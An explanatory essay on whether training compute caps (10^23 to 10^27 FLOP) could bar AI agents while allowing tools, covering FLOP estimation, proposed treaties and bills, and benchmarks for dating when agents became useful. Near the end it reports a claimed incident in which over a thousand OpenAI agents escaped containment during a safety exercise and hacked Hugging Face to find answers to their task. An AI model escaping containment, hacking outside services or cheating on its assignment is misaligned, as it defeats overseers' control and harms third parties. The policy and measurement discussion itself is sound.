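# Setting training compute caps by the compute at which AI agents became useful

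## Training compute, compute caps and AI agents

A training compute cap is a rule against training an AI model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Some proposals would use such a cap to prevent AI agents while still allowing tools, which answer a question or translate a document when a person asks and then stop. An AI agent takes a goal, such as repairing a program or filling in forms through a web browser, and works toward it by choosing and carrying out actions without a person directing each step. Agentic competence is the ability to finish multi-step software tasks in this way. The proposed caps range from about 10^23 to 10^27 operations. Whether any of them would separate tools from agents depends on how much computation went into the first useful agents and how much a developer would need to build an equally good one today.

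### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that chips perform while training a model. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, could perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and chips in real training runs fall short of their top speed. Developers therefore run many thousands of chips at once.

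Each step in the exponent is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so the highest proposed cap is ten thousand times the lowest. For comparison, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which is an order of magnitude every 17 months or so.

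### The 6ND estimate

For language models a short formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in the model that are used to process a given piece of text. D is the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a word or part of a word.

The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To pass one token forward through the model, the chip multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter, or 2N for a model with N parameters. Training then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error. This takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, bringing the total to 6N per token. The formula ignores part of the compute used by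 attention, the mechanism by which a model relates a token to the ones before it. That part grows with the length of the text, but the paper treats it as minor when the context length, in tokens, is less than twelve times the model's internal width.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a dense model, meaning it uses all 405 billion of its parameters to process every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.

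6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is the same.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, and for these the choice of N matters a great deal. Such a model splits much of each layer into separate blocks, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each of these layers has 384 routed experts and one shared expert that always runs. The router picks six. The model holds 1.6 trillion parameters in all, but only 49 billion are active for any one token. The 378 experts that the router passes over perform no multiplications for that token on the way forward, and there is nothing to correct in them on the way back. They take up memory and add no operations. With 33 trillion training tokens the sum is:

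6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 3.2 × 10^26, about 33 times the correct figure, and would make a lawful run appear to exceed a cap of 10^26. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) also supports counting only active parameters, using a more detailed formula in which training compute does not depend on the number of experts. Later tallies such as *Hugging Carbon* (2026) and *UberWeb* (2026) also count only active parameters.

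The formula uses N and D, but many companies publish neither. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from what is known about the hardware and the length of the run or, failing that, from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Figures for closed models, which include many of the early agents, have errors at least that large.

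### How a model becomes a coding agent

Suppose a user reports that an open-source program's calendar function crashes on February 29, and the maintainers give the report to an AI agent.

The model behind the agent began with pre-training, in which it learned to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text and code. Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge of programming languages and calendars but does little to make it follow instructions. Given the bug report, it might continue the text with another bug report. Post-training covers the later stages that make the model useful. Developers usually start by fine-tuning it on examples of good responses, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and has its parameters adjusted to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Code suits this method well because a computer can run the result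 and check it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training of this kind on a large stock of synthetic coding tasks, each paired with an environment in which the model's code can run.

Post-training used to take a negligible share of training compute. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train, including 5,000 for post-training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Post-training has since become more elaborate. For DeepSeek-V4, the company trained a separate specialist model for each domain, including agent tasks, and then trained one model to reproduce the specialists' abilities. A 6ND estimate based on pre-training tokens omits the compute used for post-training.

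Running the finished model, called inference, needs only the forward pass. This takes about 2N operations per token, or about 10^11 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the agent processes a million tokens while finding the calendar bug, it uses around 10^17 FLOP, leaving aside the extra compute for attention over long texts. That is about a hundred-millionth of the model's pre-training compute. A developer can therefore use many times more compute on a hard task and still stay far below the scale of a training run, and a cap on training would not limit this use.

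A model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software that lets it act. It passes the model the bug report, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output, and repeats. A scaffold can be very simple. Anthropic says it kept the scaffold minimal for the agent it built around an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and left as much control as possible to the model, which had a prompt and a tool for running shell commands. SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of this skill, is a set of 500 software problems drawn from real projects and checked by people to make sure they are solvable. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* runs, the model also works in a simple loop, with the problem description, access to the code, a set of tools and a token budget. Epoch AI uses the project's own tests to check the fix, and the prompt includes an instruction not to change them.

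Elicitation means getting the best performance out of an existing model, through better prompts and tools, further fine-tuning or repeated attempts. Anthropic notes that outside developers have greatly improved results on these problems by changing the scaffold around the same model. Part of the gain may come from extra inference. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a scaffold that made the agent stop and report its difficulties used more tokens than the plain version in every comparison. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, the scaffolds that scored higher also cost more. The paper does not conclude that the spending caused the improvement, since an agent that gets further into a puzzle also has more to do.

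### Why compute, and not capability

Training compute appeals to advocates of tool-only AI mainly because it can be estimated before a model is trained. A developer has to fix the model's size and the amount of data before a large run starts, and anyone who knows those two numbers can estimate the compute by multiplying them. Banning agentic competence would be a more direct way to ban agents, but nobody can test a model's competence until it has been trained, and by then people can copy its parameters. A model that tests poorly may also prove more capable a few months later with a better scaffold.

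Heim and Koessler, who write about AI regulation generally and do not propose a ban on agents, also point out that compute is easy to calculate and that the companies that rent out chips can verify it without seeing a developer's code or data. They add that rules based on compute are hard to evade, because a smaller training run with the same methods generally produces a weaker model. Training cost also rises with compute, so these rules fall on the developers with the most money.

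Training compute predicts a model's prediction error much more reliably than it predicts what the model can do. In the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, error fell as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute, used efficiently, cut the error by about 11 percent. But that curve doesn't show when a model will start to fix bugs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of arithmetic, where the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero and performance rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. They may be right, but all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate for agents, since a program that still crashes on February 29 has not been repaired. Either way, a regulator could not have used a scaling curve to predict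 when agents would become useful, and has to work backward from models that already are.

### Caps and reporting thresholds

Some laws already set reporting thresholds, which are amounts of training compute that trigger duties for the developer. Unlike a cap, a reporting threshold does not prohibit training above it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may contest the classification, and may train the model whether or not it succeeds. The United States had a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations under an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump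 later revoked.

A compute cap makes training runs above it illegal. Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, in a list that appears to run to mid-2025. Developers would have had to report all 33 under a reporting threshold at that level, whereas a cap at the same level, if it had been in force and obeyed, would have prevented them from training any of the 33 with that much compute.

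Mistakes also matter more with a compute cap than with a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They advise against using compute alone to determine which safety measures a developer must take, because it is too crude a proxy for risk. A cap uses compute alone to determine which models are allowed. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has some extra paperwork, and later evaluation can correct the mistake. A cap has no later stage, so harmless models above the limit are never built and agents below it remain legal.

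Whether a model exceeds a cap can depend on which compute is counted. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, while the AI Act counts everything done to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, and post-training that used little more than 3 percent of that amount would put it over. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, which is reasonable for a duty to notify but would be awkward for a prohibition.

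### The calibration problem

A cap meant to prevent agents has to be lower than the amount of compute that produces them. A natural starting point is the onset compute, the training compute of the first model to pass a stated test of agentic competence. Onset compute measures only how much one developer used with the methods available at the time, so other developers may need less. The amount they need also keeps changing as algorithms and data improve and as people learn to get more out of post-training, scaffolds and inference.

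Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came two years later and used about a quarter of that in pre-training. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, it beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison somewhat understates the newer model's compute because it leaves out post-training, but a cap just below Llama's figure would still have allowed it.

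So the cap needs to be lower than the compute at which agents became useful, by a factor that allows for later gains and for errors in the estimate. But the wider this safety margin is, the more it forbids tools that the policy is meant to keep. For example, a cap at 10^23 FLOP would have ruled out GPT-3, which could write a passable paragraph but was not useful as an agent.

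## The proposed caps and the reasons given for their levels

Most people who have proposed compute caps chose their numbers with the aim of preventing superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Caps and reporting thresholds are easy to confuse when they have the same power of ten, so this section covers them together, from lowest to highest.

### 10^23: the EU's definition of a general-purpose model

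Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU AI Act, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Its developer must then write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model that can only do one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, does not count even if its training took more compute than that.

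The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Under the 6ND formula, a model of that size reaches 10^23 FLOP at about 17 trillion training tokens. GPT-3 would exceed this threshold.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same number for a narrower purpose. It required developers to report models above 10^23 trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as viral genomes. The threshold for all other models was a thousand times higher.

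One proposal would prohibit work above 10^23, but only in post-training. It belongs to a draft treaty whose main limit is ten times higher.

### 10^24: MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of states in halting progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with anything like current methods as a threat to human survival. Their agreement has these limits:

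- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must declare the run and get approval, and the coalition monitors it and can pause it.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.
- Post-training above 10^23 is illegal as well. This limit also applies to models that predate the agreement, which people could go on using.

The draft allows for exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and the parties could change any of the numbers later. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms.

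MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the numbers. MIRI would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure them before training. It wants the threshold to allow the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing catastrophic risk. Its answer to how high is too high is "Unfortunately, nobody knows." It is also unknown how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher.

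Scaling laws can't settle where to set the caps, because they forecast only prediction error and, as MIRI points out, assume fixed algorithms and data quality, both of which are improving quickly. MIRI therefore describes its thresholds as a gamble. The parties would be betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even for someone who secretly develops better methods afterwards.

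MIRI argues for erring on the low side because so little is known. It compares the situation to driving in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the driver ought to brake hard. MIRI also thinks current models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities. AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models could substantially help novices who want biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI has announced a plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

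The resulting cap of 10^24 FLOP is well below the training compute of models of its day. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released with open weights later that year, took about 5 × 10^24. The cap would have made training either model illegal. Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3 is 460 times the cap. MIRI estimates that a training run at exactly 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, so the cap would restrict many companies that could never afford to train a frontier model.

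MIRI also considered some less important reasons to set the cap lower or higher. It expects the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and by then developers will get more out of 10^24 FLOP than they do now, which favors a lower cap. Inspectors can find 100,000 chips far more easily than 1,000, which is a reason for a higher cap, but MIRI decided not to give ease of monitoring much weight.

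A separate rule in the draft would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI thinks someone might notice a run that long. They would reach 10^22 in about a week. An owner who followed the hardware rule could therefore carry out runs that need approval without asking for it, and MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably.

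These arguments support a cap somewhere below the frontier, but they would support 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 about as well as 10^24. MIRI accepts this and describes the thresholds as its best guess at a starting point.

The institute also considers the goal of setting the cap so low that nobody ever again trains a model more capable than existing ones. It suggests that someone worried about job losses might want this, since even small improvements could matter to them. The institute's own goal is to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, and it hopes that the danger lies some way above today's best models. It recommends staying below the frontier only because it can't tell how far above those models the danger lies.

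### 10^24 again: the MAGIC moratorium

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) recommends a cap at the same level, but its argument is quite different and dates from 2023. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, addressed the recommendations to the governments about to meet at the UK's AI Safety Summit that November.

Miotti calls the cap a moratorium threshold. Only a new international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could train models above it, in a closed and heavily guarded facility. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains.) Miotti also proposes a lower "danger threshold" but gives no number for it. Companies could train models between the two thresholds if they first convinced a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Below the danger threshold, they could continue training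 as before.

Miotti describes 10^24 FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT" and gives several reasons for setting the cap there. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and concluded that machines would match the human brain in the 2020s. GPT-4 had scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Leading figures at AI companies expected AGI within a few years, and new techniques kept making models more powerful for the same amount of compute. The vast majority of AI development needed far less than 10^24 FLOP.

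Of these reasons, only the claim that most developers would be unaffected has much to do with the number, because it explains why 10^24 looked acceptable. The other reasons explain why someone in 2023 would have been alarmed by AI. Moravec estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain, which implies no particular total for training. GPT-4's exam results show what a model could do with about twenty times the compute that the cap would allow. Miotti also warns that AGI could emerge outside MAGIC if the threshold is "too low", but that danger comes from setting it too high.

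Miotti and Akash Wasil turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its main provision bans developing AI with more compute than a limit set by the signatories. Other provisions cover emergency response plans, whistleblower protection and talks on creating an agency to enforce the cap. Miotti suggests that one major country adopt a national cap first and that the treaty follow within a year. Signatories would then meet at least annually to consider changing the limit. They could lower it as algorithms improve, but governments would have to agree to each reduction.

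### 10^25: the AI Act and the Sanders–Casar bill

The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is a reporting threshold, and models above it are subject to the duties described earlier. When negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, the Commission said 10^25 FLOP would capture the most advanced models of the time, which it took to be GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The level was therefore based on where the frontier was, rather than on an estimate of when models become dangerous. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2026.

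In the United States, a bill introduced in September 2026 would tie a prohibition to the same number. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and unveiled it on September 23. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, without reference to compute. According to their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, this ban covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

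The compute figure appears in a second part of the bill, which would pause work on "advanced" AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. During the pause, the threshold would be a compute cap in the full sense. Afterward, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Breaking the law could mean up to 20 years in prison. As under the AI Act, a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro could fall above or below the threshold, depending on whether post-training counts.

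The bill also lists warning signs that are more relevant to agents than its compute figure is. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In Stan's milder account, self-modification is a sign for the department to watch for. The difference matters because existing systems may already show some of these traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. If that is right, the list would restrict agents more than the 10^25 limit would, regardless of how they were trained.

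Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and has expressed hope for medical breakthroughs. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

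### 10^26: American reporting rules

Until it was revoked in January 2025, President Biden's executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the federal government the results of their safety tests. That threshold was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, so no model known when he signed the order exceeded it.

State legislators kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that many integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. Developers of such models must report serious safety incidents, and the largest companies must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in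 December 2025 with a start date of January 2027, uses the same threshold. Neither law limits how much compute a developer may use.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, a bill in the US Senate, goes further but also falls short of a cap. It would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers could not deploy a model without complying. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the penalty for noncompliance as at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That would make the threshold slow to lower. An outdated reporting threshold lets some capable models escape testing, whereas an outdated cap with the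 same procedure would let developers build them until Congress approved a lower one.

### 10^27: Aguirre's cap on training and speed

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes limiting training to 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed caps. He would also limit the speed at which a finished model runs to 10^20 FLOP per second. None of the other proposals limits inference in this way.

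Aguirre's counting rule is also the broadest. It counts every computation whose result could have changed a model's output. Read literally, this includes generating synthetic data and training the older model that generated it. For DeepSeek-V4, it would add the compute that went into the specialist models. The rule keeps developers from avoiding a cap by splitting one large run into several smaller ones that feed into each other. But it also requires records going back several generations of models, which a developer building on another company's model may not have.

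When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, his cap was a little over twice the compute of Grok-3, which had come out a month earlier. The cap would not have outlawed any model known at the time. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year from that point, they would have reached it in about six months. Aguirre's cap would therefore have limited only further growth, while a cap of 10^24 would have sent developers back to roughly the scale of PaLM in 2022.

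The speed limit is generous too. A model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about 10^11 FLOP per token, so it would have to process a billion tokens every second to reach the limit of 10^20 FLOP per second. A coding agent that uses a million tokens to find a bug could find a thousand bugs a second without exceeding it. The limit might restrain a superintelligence that thinks much faster than people do, or a very large number of copies working as one system, but it wouldn't affect a single agent working at a normal pace.

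### What the caps are meant to stop

| Proposal | Limit (FLOP) | What counts | Above the limit | What the authors want to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft US–China agreement | 10^24, with 10^23 for post-training | Training, with a separate limit on post-training | Illegal | Superintelligence, and AGI that could automate AI research |
| MAGIC moratorium | 10^24 | Compute used to train the system | Illegal outside MAGIC | Human extinction caused by AI that surpasses people |
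| Treaty on a global compute cap | For signatories to agree | Compute used to develop the system | Illegal | The dangers of advanced AI to civilization |
| Sanders–Casar pause | 10^25 | Training operations | Paused until federal rules exist | Superintelligence, which a separate clause bans permanently |
| Aguirre's cap | 10^27, and 10^20 per second in use | Every computation that contributed | Illegal | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once |

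Only Aguirre's proposal makes autonomy part of the target. He takes AGI to mean autonomous general intelligence and wants developers to build tools that lack at least one of those three properties. He would accept an agent that is good at a narrow job, or a broadly knowledgeable system that acts only when asked. But his cap is the most permissive of the five, and he relies on other measures to limit autonomy, including strict legal liability for systems that combine all three properties. Someone who adopted his number without the liability rules would have a cap a thousand times higher than MIRI's and little else to stop developers from building such systems.

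It would be unfair to call the other proposals failures because agents arrived below their caps. The MIRI authors knew that capable models existed slightly above 10^24 FLOP and did not consider them dangerous in the way the cap was meant to prevent. Their cap would fail by its own standard if someone trained a superintelligence with less than 10^24 FLOP, and a program that repairs software is far less capable than a superintelligence.

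The same objection applies to anyone who borrows one of these numbers for a tool-only policy. A cap at 10^24 FLOP could be only slightly below the compute at which agents became useful, or even above it. It seems cautious because its authors hope that superintelligence would take much more. But advocates of a tool-only policy have one advantage over MIRI. The first useful agents already exist, so outsiders can at least estimate how much compute was used to train them, while nobody can look up how much a superintelligence would take.

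Concern about agency is part of the reasoning behind these proposals. Scher and colleagues distinguish the risks of AI as an increasingly capable tool, which they think humanity can probably survive, from the risk of systems that "don't remain passive tools" and become able to disempower people. They cite the growing length of the software tasks that AI can finish as evidence that models are getting better at pursuing goals. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders gave a more recent example when he announced his bill, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

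Agents also matter to the MIRI proposal because an automated AI researcher would be an agent that plans experiments, writes the code and acts on the results for days at a time. MIRI worries that if such systems became common, inspectors would find it harder to verify the research limits that the agreement depends on. An agent trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would weaken the case for MIRI's cap if it could do AI research, but not if it could only do simple coding.

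## How to define the moment agentic competence emerged

To calculate onset compute, we first have to choose the test that an agent must pass to count as useful. The first useful agent appeared in May 2024 if the test consists mostly of small software repairs, but more than a year later if it requires dependable work on hour-long tasks. The main candidates for the test are SWE-bench Verified, the desktop benchmark OSWorld, a measure called the time horizon, and the observed use of agents in paid work.

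### SWE-bench Verified

Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real repair to one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent does not see the tests used to score it. Some failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they show whether the agent has fixed the bug. Others passed both before and after, so they show whether it has broken anything else. For the February 29 crash, one test might request that date and another might check that March still has 31 days. An agent that fails either test gets no credit for the problem.

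The word "Verified" refers to a cleanup of an older benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, three people to each, and OpenAI discarded 68 percent of them. The most common fault was a test that could reject a correct solution. In one case an agent could pass only by reproducing, word for word, a warning message that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the original benchmark and 33.2 percent of the cleaned version, although part of that gain came from the cleaned version's larger share of easy problems.

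The reviewers also estimated how long each repair would take a developer. They put 196 of the 500 problems at under 15 minutes and only 45 at over an hour. An agent could therefore score 39 percent by solving only the problems estimated at under 15 minutes, and 91 percent without solving any estimated at over an hour.

Contamination is a problem because the human repairs are public and AI developers train on public code. In its own runs, Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history so that the agent can't look up the answer. These precautions don't help if the model memorized the answer in pre-training. Developers can also train for the test, since repairs that can be checked automatically are well suited to reinforcement learning. A score alone doesn't show how much of the gain carries over to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* raises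 the same doubt about the recent speedup in programming and mathematics, which may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Scores also depend on the scaffold. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7 percent of an easier subset, SWE-bench Lite, with an early scaffold and 28.3 percent with a later one. The benchmark's developers now publish a comparison that runs every model with the same minimal agent, but they warn that results from the agent's two main versions are not necessarily comparable. Epoch AI's scores rose significantly in February 2026 when it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits. Epoch labels the benchmark "flawed" and has estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems contain errors.

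### OSWorld

OSWorld tests whether an agent can use a live desktop by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. A task might involve editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, and a script then checks the resulting files and settings. A policy that would stop agents from filling in forms on someone's behalf needs a test like this, because SWE-bench Verified doesn't involve a screen.

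Coding and computer use may have different onset dates and different onset compute, because a model can fail on a desktop by misreading a small icon even if its plan was sound. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, supports treating them separately. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields but at different levels, and it expects the length of task that AI can handle to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

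The benchmark also has a second version, so a threshold has to name the version as well as the score. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6 percent for that model at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The usefulness of an agent that needs 75 minutes depends on how long the same job takes a person and whether anyone is waiting for it, which the score doesn't measure. A check of the final files can also miss harm done along the way, such as an email the agent should not have sent. Like the coding benchmark, OSWorld gives developers a fixed target to train for, and it covers only the programs and tasks its designers chose.

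### METR's time horizon

A benchmark percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the problems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposes a measure based on human working time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with 50 percent probability. It does not measure how long the agent runs, and METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they finish.

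The researchers collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from seconds to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and the geometric mean of the successful attempts became the task's length. Each model then tried each task about eight times. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

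Here t is the task's length for a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the probability of success is σ(0), or one half.

The curve also shows roughly how far a 50 percent success rate is from reliable work. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86 with natural logarithms. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed 80 percent of the time on 12-minute tasks, and 95 percent of the time only on tasks of about two minutes. The two-minute figure is an extrapolation, because the dataset is too small to measure such high success rates with confidence. Errors also accumulate, so an agent with an independent 80 percent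 chance of completing each step of a five-step job finishes the whole job about a third of the time.

One hour is a sensible threshold for useful work. Kwa and colleagues judge that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as economically relevant projects take around that long. One of their examples, a 56-minute task, is to work out from samples how to convert data files from one format to another and write a script that does it. A ten-minute task is at most the easiest meaningful step in a real project.

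But the time a task takes depends on who does it. When METR tried the method on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. An hour of contractor work could take a maintainer three to twelve minutes. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

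The time horizon measurements have wide errors. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks often creates an error of a factor of two in either direction, and that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. This makes calibration harder, because a threshold depends on the level of the horizon, which is less certain than the doubling time.

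A threshold below half an hour would be even worse. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that difficulty for the models was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. So a model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

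### Use in paid work

Customers and employees give agents work that no benchmark designer selected, with vague instructions and no hidden tests. If they keep delegating it, the agents are presumably worth something to them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers' use of agents costs as much as $23,000 a day in compute.

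Usage is a poor way to date the emergence of agentic competence, however. An AI company's staff have unusual access to agents and a reason to try them early. Elsewhere, adoption depends on price, security rules and whether anyone has built a convenient product. Sales figures for coding assistants also combine agents with autocomplete, which suggests the next line and leaves every decision to the programmer. Companies can also market agents before they work well. The startup Cognition introduced Devin as an AI software engineer in March 2024, before any model is known to have passed even the lowest threshold considered below. The limited preview of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 is a more plausible commercial starting point.

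### The same onset under different tests

Suppose a regulator sets the test at 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, passes with 33.2 percent, but only with the best scaffold OpenAI tried. Given how much scaffolds changed GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a better one might have let GPT-4 pass too, moving the onset back to 2023.

If the threshold is 50 percent, which model qualifies first depends on about five problems. Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, scored 49 percent with the company's minimal scaffold, or about 245 of 500 problems. If the regulator requires the full 250 and no better scaffold solves the missing five, the first model to qualify is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which scored about 62 percent. Epoch AI estimates that 25 to 50 of the problems may be faulty, so a five-problem gap means very little.

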